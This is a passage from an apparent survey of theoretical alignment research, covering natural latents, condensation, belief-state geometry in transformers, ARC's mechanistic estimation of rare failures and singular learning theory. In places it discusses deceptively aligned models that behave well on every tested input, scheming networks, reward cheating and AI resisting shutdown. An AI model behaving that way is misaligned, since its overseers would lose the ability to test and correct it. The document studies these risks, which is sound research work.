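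Other work on the subject appeared in 2026. *What Capable Agents Must Know* looks for theorems of the same type about decisions under uncertainty, and Altair, who had defended the mathematical route to alignment, co-wrote an analysis of world models in agents that maximize reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and so as a reason to train a language model to simulate the environments in which agents work. The theorem supports this project only indirectly, because if it applied to today's best language agents, they would already contain the model that the project sets out to build.

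Richens and colleagues also note that they proved only that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses this information to plan. They hope people will be able to extract such models from capable agents and use them to check whether a plan is safe, including in areas where the agent knows more than its supervisors. They left developing methods that work at that scale to future research.

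### Predicting what any agent will do

These theorems bear mostly on the prediction claim. The world-model theorem is closer to what that claim requires than anything in MIRI's published work, because it applies to every agent that reaches a measurable level of competence, including a network that nobody understands. But it predicts only what the agent knows, and two agents with the same knowledge can act very differently if they have different goals. The power-seeking theorems are about what agents do, but they are weakest on which goals agents will have. Combining the two lines of research would still require a theory of the goals that training produces, and the work on how habits spread in reinforcement learning is a more promising source for that than either.

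Richens and colleagues chose not to assume that agents are rational and used standard tools from reinforcement learning and probability. Their success shows that people can prove general facts about agents, but it doesn't show that doing so requires a theory of rational agency.

The power-seeking theorems give some support to the deconfusion claim, partly through their failures. Before 2019, people argued about whether "most" goals would lead an AI system to resist shutdown without saying how they were counting. Turner and colleagues defined the word exactly, which allowed Thorstad to show how the count changes when someone models the off state differently, and Turner to identify the assumption that made his own theorem misleading about trained systems. As for incidental usefulness, a team that trains language models has cited the world-model theorem, but only to motivate its project. Neither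 line of research offers a design for an agent, so neither helps with precise specification.

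## Theories of concepts and their tests in neural networks

Richens and colleagues assume in their theorem that the agent and the observer agree on the possible states of the world. The observer can recover the odds of a door opening because both sort its positions into "open" and "closed". A trained network might instead divide the world in ways that match none of our words. We could then neither give it the goal of protecting people's health nor check whether it was doing so, because nothing inside it would correspond to our concept of health.

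Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, describes what some researchers hope to do about this. They would find the concepts a system already uses, locate a part of it that works like a utility function, and replace that part with the user's values, expressed in those concepts. The plan requires that the system's goal can be separated from the rest of the system, and Belrose and Pope doubted that this is true of trained networks. The survey estimates that one to ten people work on this plan full time.

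The plan also requires that different minds arrive at roughly the same concepts. They might not, because two theories can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal workings, a point the philosopher W. V. Quine popularized. In practice, concepts seem to match fairly well. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Researchers also find patterns inside neural networks that they recognize as familiar concepts, and separately trained networks have similar internal patterns. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites this evidence and looks for conditions that would guarantee a match.

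### Natural latents

A latent variable, such as the bias of a coin, is a quantity that explains patterns in what people observe but that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. For a coin flipped 1,000 times, these conditions can be applied by treating the first 500 flips and the last 500 as two separate pieces of data.

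Mediation means that the pieces of data are independent once you know the latent variable. If you don't know a coin's bias and you see 350 heads in the first half of the flips, you should expect about 350 in the second half. If you already know that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, seeing the first half doesn't help you predict the second.

Redundancy means that you can recover the latent variable from any one piece of data. For a coin that is close to fair, 500 flips estimate the bias with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 0.02, and another 500 flips estimate it equally well. Wentworth and Lorell measure the leftover uncertainty by H(Λ | X), the average number of bits still needed to specify the latent variable Λ after seeing the data X. Redundancy requires H(Λ | X) to be small for each piece X.

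Each condition rules out something that the other allows. The complete list of the first 500 results satisfies mediation, because someone who has the list learns nothing more from the first half. But it fails redundancy, because nobody could reconstruct it from the last 500 flips. A variable that never changes trivially satisfies redundancy but fails mediation, because it doesn't explain the correlation between the halves. Whether a variable is a natural latent also depends on how the data is divided. The bias is approximately a natural latent of the two halves, but not of 1,000 separate flips, because a single flip gives almost no information about it.

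The temperature of a gas is a natural example for Wentworth, who wants a theory of agents that resembles statistical mechanics. Measuring any moderately large portion of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same temperature, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about the detailed motions in one portion from those in a distant one.

### Why natural latents translate

Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the two halves of the data, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. They may still think in completely different terms. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can always work out her variable from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

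Natural latents translate because Bob's variable must contain the information in Alice's. Alice can read her variable off either half, so it is information that the two halves share, and Bob's variable accounts for everything the halves have in common.

Nothing else is guaranteed to translate, because Bob could simply memorize the first 500 flips and treat the list as his explanation of the later ones, which would satisfy mediation. Alice can get her variable from Bob's list only if the first half of the flips alone determines it. Bob could equally well have memorized the second half, so that half alone must determine her variable too. Redundancy is the combination of these two requirements.

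The theorem tolerates small errors, which matters because real examples are almost never exact. Suppose Carol treats every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two answers nearly always agree unless the coin is very close to fair. On average, someone who has seen every flip in the second batch still has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer, compared with one bit for the toss of a fair coin. By the theorem, someone who knows the exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's first answer. A person who thinks in precise biases can therefore nearly always work out Carol's cruder concept of whether the coin favors heads.

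All of this depends on Alice and Bob making the same predictions and agreeing on how to divide the data. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Counting the heads in Bob's list is easy, but a translation out of billions of network weights might be too complicated for anyone to find. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have the hard task of working out which words refer to which variables.

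Natural latents also don't exist for every set of data. Wentworth and Lorell's examples are coins, dice, gases and systems in which some quantity barely changes over time. Aligning an AI system requires concepts such as harm and consent, and it is much less clear that separate pieces of evidence would each be enough to determine them. The paper reports no test on a trained network, although Wentworth and Lorell hope that others will build on it in theory and experiment.

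### Condensation and the well-organized library

A natural latent is a single variable that several pieces of data share. In a 2025 paper on condensation, the mathematician Sam Eisenstat considered how to organize everything there is to know about some data into separate concepts. Demski (2025), in his review *Condensation*, explains the theory by comparing it with ordinary data compression. A compressed file is short, but you usually have to unpack all of it to look up one fact. Eisenstat's theory ignores total length and measures how much you have to read to answer a given question.

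Demski imagines an information desk. The clerks know nothing and rely on notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. A guest asks all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk fetches, without regard to shelf space or the clerk's thinking.

For example, suppose an explanation of fluid mechanics takes 30 pages and an explanation of population dynamics takes 20. Both also need the same 10 pages on differential equations. The table shows how many pages the clerk has to fetch.

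| Arrangement | Asked about fluid mechanics | Asked about population dynamics | Asked about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two notebooks, each with its own copy of the equations | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| One notebook with everything | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Three notebooks, one of them for the equations | 40 | 30 | 60 |

Only the three-notebook arrangement keeps the number of pages fetched to the minimum for every request, which Eisenstat calls perfect condensation. In the formal version, the notebooks are latent variables and the pages are bits. A condensation is perfect if the notebooks fetched for any set of questions contain exactly as much information as the answers.

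These costs largely determine how to arrange the library. A request about both subjects fetches 60 pages and one about population dynamics fetches 30, so the other 30 pages must be tagged with fluid mechanics alone. By the same reasoning, 20 pages are tagged with population dynamics alone, and the remaining 10 carry both tags. Eisenstat's main theorem extends this from the number of pages to their contents. If two people each find a nearly perfect condensation of the same data, their latent variables approximately correspond, and each can translate into the other's terms. When both condensations are perfect, any notebook, together with the more widely tagged ones above it, determines its counterpart in the other library.

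Condensation covers more than natural latents do. In the coin example, the bias goes in the notebook that has every tag, and the results of individual flips go in notebooks with a single tag. The theory of natural latents covers only the shared part, which here is the bias. Condensation also allows for concepts that only some questions share, such as differential equations in a library that also covers French history. Researchers who compared the theories in 2026 found that any natural latent can serve as the one shared notebook in a simple condensation, which makes the agreement between natural latents a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

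Eisenstat also considers Wentworth's approach too objective, because it suggests that there is one correct way to describe the world. He would prefer a theory of what different observers can have in common. Demski points out that the current mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which one set of concepts is correct.

### Where condensation falls short

Perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, and sometimes it can't even be closely approximated. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a third person notes whether the results match. Each of the three answers contains 1 bit, but any two determine the third, so two answers contain 2 bits and so do all three. In a perfect library, a request for any two answers would therefore fetch everything, which means that no notebook could have only one tag. A request for one answer should fetch 1 bit and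 leave 1 bit, which must be in a notebook tagged with the other two answers. The same is true for each answer, so there must be three such notebooks with 3 bits in all, but the library should contain only 2.

Demski also thinks the theory is not a very good model of thinking, because it ignores how much computation thinking takes. The rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial to him, and the theorem depends on it. If guests asked one question at a time and shelf space were free, the library that required the least reading would have a separate notebook for each question and no shared concepts. He suggests that a better theory might weigh shelf space against reading. He still sees condensation as real progress toward representations organized around how people use them. In a follow-up, *Condensation and relevance* (2026), he describes the advantage as "local relevance", meaning that someone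 can answer a typical question from a small part of the stored information.

One reader of the review asked why condensation should give any hope of interpreting AI systems, since different kinds of AI may organize information differently. Someone replied that Eisenstat's theorem gives at least some evidence that different minds would organize the same problem in similar ways. The reader asked how strong this evidence was and remained pessimistic about mathematical theories for alignment, writing that they tend to be too general, rest their theorems on questionable assumptions, and leave out important factors such as how much computation is needed. The claim about different minds is reasonable, but the theorem covers only minds that organize information nearly perfectly by condensation's measure.

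In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) has since looked for weaker conditions that would apply to more kinds of data. Under one of these, almost perfect condensation, a concept must still be recoverable when a few of the relevant observations are missing. His example is a bag of dice with unknown biases, where each observation combines the rolls of several dice and each die contributes to many observations. He would like examples that are "a bit less artificial".

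Concepts are hard to find because those at similar scales get mixed up with each other. In a picture of a tree, for example, the position of the tree and the shape of one branch should be separate concepts, but if you never look at the area around the branch, you also know less about the tree.

Eisenstat expects that in such cases one person's concept will correspond to a few of another's. His example is a random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps left or right at random. Alice remembers where the walker was after 50 steps, while Bob remembers the positions after 45 and 55. Neither of Bob's positions is equivalent to Alice's, but together they usually determine hers to within a step or two.

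In 2026 one researcher made a first attempt to apply condensation to trained networks, including GPT-2 small, an early language model. The researcher extracted features, which are directions in a network's internal activity, and calculated how well they would work as notebooks for questions about short passages of text. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding readable features, scored better than an older statistical method on the opening words of children's stories but worse when the network had to recognize a repeated word. The work compares tools for extracting features and doesn't test Eisenstat's theorem. A test would require extracting concepts from a network in two independent ways and checking that they agree whenever both score well.

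### A prediction that came from physics

The strongest experimental evidence comes from computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) traces one of the theory's central ideas to a 1989 paper by James Crutchfield and Karl Young. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used the theory to predict what they would find inside a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

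They assumed that the text comes from a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and prints a symbol with each move. In a simple example from their paper, the machine prints a 0, then a 1, then either a 0 or a 1 at random, and starts again. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle.

An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is a 1. A machine due to print a 1 would certainly have done so, and one due to print a random digit would have printed a 1 half the time. So the observer should now assign a probability of 2/3 to the random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the next digit is a 0, it is equally likely to be the random digit or the fixed 0.

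At that point the observer expects a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, exactly as at the start, but the two situations are different. If another 0 appears, so that the observer has read 1, 0, 0, the next digit must be a 1. If the observer has read only a single 0 from the start, the next digit is a 1 with probability 2/3. Shai and colleagues call the observer's probabilities for the hidden states a belief state. To update it after seeing a symbol x, the observer calculates

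η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1)

Here η is the list of probabilities, and T(x) is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the chance that the machine prints x while moving from the first to the second. The division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The theory implies that the best predictor must track every difference between belief states that could affect any later symbol, even when it has no effect on the next one. A transformer learns only to predict the next symbol, but if it discards such a difference, it may predict worse several symbols later. Shai and colleagues therefore expected trained transformers to contain belief states.

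### Finding the fractal

A belief state over three hidden states is three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues could calculate this shape before they looked inside any network.

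They trained a small transformer on text from the process and recorded the 64 numbers (activations) at its last layer for every input. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of those numbers that came closest to the correct belief state for each input. The resulting points reproduced the fractal.

A regression with 64 input variables can find patterns that aren't there, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training. A regression fitted on 20 percent of the text inputs still worked on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the belief states among the text inputs, which kept the target shape but broke its connection to the text, the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

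In Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities reveal the belief state, so the fractal might have been a by-product of ordinary prediction. Shai and colleagues ruled this out for a second process, which generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, the same pattern that makes perfect condensation impossible. Many of this process's 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between belief states in the network closely matched the theoretical distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that it didn't need to predict the next bit, though this information was spread over several layers.

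The result was not a mathematical necessity, because a transformer built by hand can predict this process perfectly without storing the belief states in such a simple form. Shai and colleagues had not shown that the networks update their beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that attention heads, which combine information from different positions, carry out a restricted version of Bayesian updating. By adapting the equations of optimal prediction to those restrictions, they could predict the networks' internal patterns in detail.

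Belief states differ somewhat from natural latents. A belief state satisfies the mediation condition, because once it is known, the past gives no further information about the future. But it may fail the redundancy condition, because it can be computed from the past but generally not from the future alone. Finding belief states in transformers therefore doesn't confirm Wentworth and Lorell's theory. It does support the general hope behind the theory, because the structure of the data determined what the network contained precisely enough for people to predict it.

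### How a network divides up the world

If the world consists of N independent parts with three states each, a network needs 3^N − 1 dimensions to represent a complete belief state, but only 2N to represent separate beliefs about each part. For five parts, that is 242 dimensions compared with 10. A network that tracks the parts separately has in effect divided the world into concepts.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five such processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single symbol from a vocabulary of 432, so nothing in the text marked the processes apart. The trained network used about 11 dimensions, with the five processes in nearly separate subspaces. Larger networks with room for the full 242 dimensions did the same. Simpler recurrent networks also tended to separate the processes, though less cleanly.

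The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones, which made the correct beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. A network that tracks the processes separately then predicts worse than it could. Networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps, and expanded to more only later, where the noise was high. This is mixed evidence on whether a network's concepts will match reality. Networks do discover parts without being told about them, but they also tend to treat those parts as separate when they are not quite independent.

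### From toy networks to language models

These networks had been trained only on the artificial processes. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for belief states in six open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which had been trained on ordinary text. The researchers gave each language model 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model, with no explanation, so it had to infer the process as it read. They used 40 processes, 30 of them new designs that were unlikely to be in the training data.

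A linear probe recovered the correct belief state from the activations with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Some of this accuracy was not specific to belief states, since the probes also did surprisingly well on sequences with only short-range patterns. The interventions are stronger evidence. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different belief state, the model's predictions shifted to match that state, while editing in a randomly chosen belief state had no such effect. But the edit also changes the model's beliefs about the next letter, and this alone could account for much of the shift. The smallest model gave weaker results, and the models could predict the tested processes well.

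Natural language has no known list of hidden states to compare with. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got around this by adding a hidden variable whose states he knew. He had a language model write ordinary-looking text while he nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. He ordered the directions in a ring, and about once every 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) the active direction switched to one of its two neighbors. He then trained a small transformer on 400,000 of these documents.

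The new network tracked the hidden direction with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the direction changed without regard to the ring, scored 0.41. Most of the tracking therefore came from recognizing each direction rather than from having learned which direction tends to follow which.

The arrangement of the eight directions inside the network is more relevant to concepts. Jerpelea searched for a plane in which their average activations form a circle. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted best, but not in either of his control networks. Only the planted sequence connected the directions, so the network's internal map must have come from the order in which they appeared in the text. The circle explained only 38 percent of the variation, and it was visible only when he looked for it specifically.

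In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in the language model Gemma-2-9B as it processed ordinary web text. He looked for groups of features that form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Five of 13 candidates passed a test of whether a position within the shape predicts the next word better than any single feature. One of these seemed to represent grammatical person, with corners for "I", "you" and "they". But a second model could not reliably recognize the text near the "you" corner, and the paper is inconsistent about whether one of three randomly assembled comparison groups also passed the test. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

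The evidence is therefore weaker for data that are more like real language, and so far it doesn't cover the concepts that alignment researchers most need. For example, nobody has found a belief state about whether a person is being harmed, or shown that two different networks have the same one.

### Borrowed theory and the four claims

Natural latents and condensation bear mainly on the deconfusion claim. People could once only argue about whether an alien mind would have our concepts. Wentworth and Lorell gave the question a provable answer for one class of cases, and Eisenstat did the same for whole systems of concepts. A skeptic can now point to the exact assumption that fails in a real network, such as perfect agreement on predictions. However, neither theory has yet changed how people train or examine networks, so there is little evidence that alignment depends on them.

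The belief-state experiments are weak evidence for the incidental usefulness of HRAD, because the theory behind them came from physicists studying chaos. They did help people understand language models that others had built, and alignment researchers deserve credit for seeing that the theory applied to transformers. The experiments' success shows that an abstract theory can correctly predict what is inside a network, and that such a theory need not come from the study of ideal agents.

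These forecasts are about systems that nobody designed by hand, as the prediction claim requires, but they predict what a network represents, not what it will do. The theory describes the best possible predictor of some data and leaves out goals and choices, so it is not a theory of rational agency. None of this work helps with precise specification, because a list of an agent's concepts does not determine how the agent should act on them.

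## Theory that starts from neural networks instead of ideal agents

Computational mechanics could predict what transformers contain because it describes the text that a network learns from, whatever the network is like. Some critics of agent foundations want equally general principles about the networks themselves. They share MIRI's worry that safety methods found by trial and error may stop working on more capable systems, so they agree that alignment needs theory, but they would start by assuming that the system is a neural network trained by gradient descent.

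### How much to assume about future AI

Researchers can examine only the AI systems that exist, so they have to make assumptions about later ones. In 2023 one critic described this as a trade-off between robustness and tractability. Stronger assumptions let researchers prove or measure more, but make their conclusions less likely to apply to the systems that matter. Researchers who adjust today's chatbots until they behave well assume that future systems will be much like them. Those who study ideal agents assume only that future systems will be agents of some kind, which is too little to prove much that an engineer could use. The critic proposed a middle course, now called the science of deep learning by those who pursue it, in which researchers assume that future systems will be neural networks and look for regularities in how these networks learn.

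The critic had in mind a danger that Soares calls the sharp left turn, in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but the training that kept it well behaved does not. According to the quantization model of how networks learn, a network acquires many separate small skills, roughly in order of usefulness. If that is right, a network is unlikely to discover late in training a compact skill that makes it far better at everything, because gradient descent would have found something so useful and easy to learn much earlier. Other researchers dispute such findings, but experiments on existing networks can settle the dispute.

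Learned objectives were another reason for the proposal. A system ends up with an unintended objective because of how gradient descent shaped it, and a theory meant to cover every possible agent explains little about one particular training method. The critic conceded that the science of deep learning can't determine which goals a very capable system ought to have.

One reader objected that such principles may not hold after a change of architecture. Even if people align a transformer, it might then write a more capable successor that works differently, perhaps a search program or a network with a learning rule copied from the brain. Human values would have to carry over to that successor too, and the reader thought that preventing such a change would be as hard as halting AI development now. MIRI's attempt to replace gradient descent would have been a deliberate change of this kind.

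In 2016, before transformers existed, Christiano described how he thought people would build transformative AI. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) finds that the description fits the systems of 2026, and he expects even less to change between now and AI that is broadly better than people. Ten years of continuity is good evidence about systems that people design, but weaker evidence about those that AI will design. But whoever reached the reader's second step would already have an aligned AI to help with the theory of the next one.

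### Estimating rare failures without sampling

Christiano founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) and returned to lead it in 2026. He uses the language model GPT-5.6 to explain what he thinks is missing. Anyone can measure how often it solves math problems drawn at random from a simple distribution, but nobody can work out the rate by analyzing the network. He argues that people have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a computation in physics and mathematics. He believes they can do the same for neural networks, which are only much larger.

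ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why this would help with safety. Suppose developers have a program that reads a model's output and flags a catastrophe. They want to know how often the model triggers the flag and to train the model until it almost never does. The usual method is to run the model on random inputs and count the flags. Now suppose that a flag requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is one in 10^18, so a developer would need about 10^18 runs to see a flag. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the chance of each with about a million runs and multiply the results, using about three million runs in all.

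ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the system and not from the assumption that unseen cases resemble the ones seen. The term has no formal definition. Suppose a function takes 100 bits as input, a rough analysis suggests that its outputs average zero, and someone checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. An ordinary statistician would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would add up the checked cases, keep the estimate of zero for the rest, and give an average of 100/2^100, which is practically zero.

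This seems unreasonable, since the statistician is probably right. ARC replies that if the function always outputs 1, there must be a reason, and the estimator should be given an explanation that includes it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the belief behind this reply the "no coincidence principle". ARC insists on an explanation because a deceptively aligned model would behave well on every input a tester tries.

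The Matching Sampling Principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling if it has a good explanation to work from. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 for 49 percent of inputs, while a rough analysis suggests 50 percent. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Suppose also that only the first ten bits affect the output, so there are only 1,024 distinct cases. If the explanation includes this fact, the estimator can run each case once and get the exact answer. With only 512 runs, it tests half the cases and counts half of the remaining cases as ones. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples.

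In the general statement, the explanation can be about as long as the list of the network's weights. The estimator gets as much computing time as 1/ε² sample runs would take, and its estimate must satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The right-hand side is the average squared error of an estimate from this many samples. In the first version, the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC fixed this by giving the network a second input, a context, and asking for accurate estimates on average over random contexts. There are too many contexts for a short explanation to list an answer for each.

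An explanation is useful only if somebody can find it, so ARC also conjectures that a second algorithm could build the explanation while the network trains, using a comparable amount of compute. If it used the same amount as training, developers would need twice as much compute to produce a model they could check this way.

The explanation would be for an algorithm to use, and ARC expects it could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. This hope differs from deconfusion, which Soares defined by what people can think about clearly. ARC's researchers would need to understand what an explanation is, but nobody would have to understand any particular network.

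### Networks with random weights

ARC has made the most progress with networks whose weights are random. Its main method, cumulant propagation, calculates how the distribution of possible inputs changes as it passes through each layer.

A tiny network shows how an average output can be calculated without running the network. It takes two independent random inputs, x₁ and x₂, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One neuron computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and another computes 2x₁. Each replaces negative results with zero, and the output is three times the first minus the second. Before the replacement, the neurons' values follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Replacing the negative values with zero raises each mean to 0.399 times the standard deviation. The two means are therefore 0.399 and 0.798, and the average output is 3 × 0.399 − 0.798 = 0.399. An estimate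 from 100 random runs would typically be off by 0.15, and one from 10,000 runs by 0.015.

In deeper networks, the values stop following bell curves after the first layer. The algorithm needs further statistics, called cumulants, which describe how neurons vary together in pairs, in threes and so on. Tracking larger groups gives a better estimate but takes more computation. A full table for groups of three in a layer of 256 neurons has about 17 million entries, so ARC found a more compact way to store it.

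Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved that this method beats sampling on simple layered networks that are wide enough. With a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, sampling takes on the order of n times as much computing to reach the same accuracy, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The proof assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial, but the experiments used the standard function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the method was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

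The results on rare events are closer to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues had networks output 1 when a final value passed a high threshold and 0 otherwise. They gave the estimator about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The estimator's typical error was still under 30 percent for events a hundred times rarer, about two in a million.

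The theoretical error analysis showed that two corrections were necessary, and when Wu and colleagues left them out, the method no longer became more accurate in wider networks. The method's advantage is smaller in practice than it looks, because they measured it in arithmetic operations, and their current code spends most of its running time on steps that make up little of that count.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes related methods for other random problems, such as estimating how likely a random set of logical conditions is to be satisfied. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu offered outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimators of random networks.

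### What a trained network would require

In June 2026, Michael Winer described how ARC hopes to use these estimators to align an AI. Developers would monitor a model's training and detect structure as gradient descent adds it to the weights. They would turn that structure into advice for an estimator, which would calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure on a given range of inputs. Then they would train the model to make that estimate smaller, without needing any example of the model causing a catastrophe.

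Watching a network train matters because the finished network may be impossible to analyze. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. Someone could scramble a network's weights in the same way. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording the network's structure as it forms.

Most of the plan has yet to be worked out, starting with how to detect structure. Winer wrote that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". His best guess is that an explanation should be a form of compression. For example, the rules of some board games, a training algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce the game-playing network AlphaZero. But that description is nearly useless in practice,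 because using it would require repeating the whole training. A longer description that takes less time to run might be more useful.

ARC reported partial progress in 2025 on networks with one hidden layer where only the last set of weights is trained. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights.

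The estimators also assume that inputs come from a known mathematical distribution, which isn't true of the requests people send to a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn about the world by sampling, because the world hasn't been trained to fool anyone, but it has spent little time on the details. The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores behavior, to define what the model should be aligned to, and ARC has spent even less time on choosing it. Winer called this the most neglected part of the agenda. An optional last step would detect deception and cheating on rewards by recognizing when a model's output looks good for an unusual reason, but he said he couldn't begin to explain how it would work.

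A former ARC researcher argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that finding explanations requires solving capacity allocation, roughly the problem of how to divide a limited explanation among everything a network does. He thought this was extremely hard and saw no way to begin. According to a later reply, the plan has since become more concrete and probably avoids the problem. In the new version, an estimator needs an explanation only for a network's structure, not for whatever is random about it. This removes the obstacle in theory, but ARC would have to explain a trained network to show that it is gone.

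Christiano thinks that good explanations very likely exist, but he sees a less than even chance that finding one takes about as much computation as training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Dewey had given HRAD about the same chance of being very helpful. The two estimates measure different things, but a low chance of success doesn't distinguish ARC's work from MIRI's.

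### The shape of the loss

Researchers can already apply singular learning theory to trained networks, though only to answer a narrower question. They measure how complex a network's solution is by altering the weights slightly and observing how the training error, or loss, changes. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory, and the nonprofit Timaeus set out to apply it to alignment.

Two networks can have equally low loss even though training has to set the weights of one much more precisely. If the weights are a position on a map and the loss is the height of the ground, that network sits at the bottom of a narrow pit and the other on a broad valley floor. For example, a network might have one weight, w, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, with the lowest loss at w = 0. If the loss is w², w can move by 0.01 in either direction before the loss rises by 0.0001. If the loss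 is w⁴, w can move by 0.1 before the loss rises by the same amount. Finding the first region takes about 6.6 bits of information and finding the second takes about 3.3, so the second solution is simpler in this sense.

The theory describes this with the learning coefficient, λ. As the permitted rise in loss, ε, gets smaller, the volume of weight settings within it shrinks roughly like ε^λ. The coefficient is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. In an ordinary statistical model, every parameter contributes 1/2, so people can measure complexity by counting parameters. A neural network usually has many combinations of weights that can change with little or no effect, so its coefficient can be far below half the number of weights.

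Watanabe showed that an ideal Bayesian learner with n training examples favors solutions that keep this sum low:

n × loss + λ × ln n

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 100, and solution B has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 150. With 10,000 examples, the sum is about 2,020 for A and 2,380 for B, so the learner prefers A. With 100,000 examples, it is about 12,150 for A and 11,730 for B. The learner therefore switches fairly suddenly to the more complex and more accurate solution once it has enough data. Real networks learn by gradient descent, however, so they are not guaranteed to behave like the ideal learner.

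Researchers have looked for similar stages in small transformers by estimating the coefficient repeatedly during training. It changed in distinct periods that coincided with changes in the networks' internal structure and behavior. Others have used the theory to find separate subcircuits within a network that would generalize to new cases in different ways. This is relevant to examples like CoinRun, where more than one goal was consistent with the training.

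The coefficient measures how complicated a solution is, but not what the solution does. It could still be useful in the dispute over the counting argument for deceptive alignment, since Hubinger's version requires an estimate of how simple a scheming network is. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether the coefficient can predict when a model's abilities or honesty will change abruptly. Another open question is whether susceptibilities, another measure from the theory, could show which changes in the training data would produce a desired change in behavior.

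### A 1964 theorem in Lean

The "singular" in the theory's name refers to places where the low ground has no smooth shape. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right output is always zero. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is a perfect solution, so the solutions form two lines that cross. Irving notes in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that any singular shape can be described in new coordinates that make it smooth and easier to analyze. For example, recording the direction of travel as well as the position separates the two lines at the crossing. Mathematicians call this a resolution of singularities. MathWorld's *Resolution of Singularities* cites Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 proof that one exists for a very broad class of shapes, and Watanabe's theory relies on this result to define and calculate the coefficient.

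Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026, takes its name partly from this theorem. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, founded it with colleagues from the institute and from Timaeus. They plan to pursue several theoretical approaches at once and to automate much of the work.

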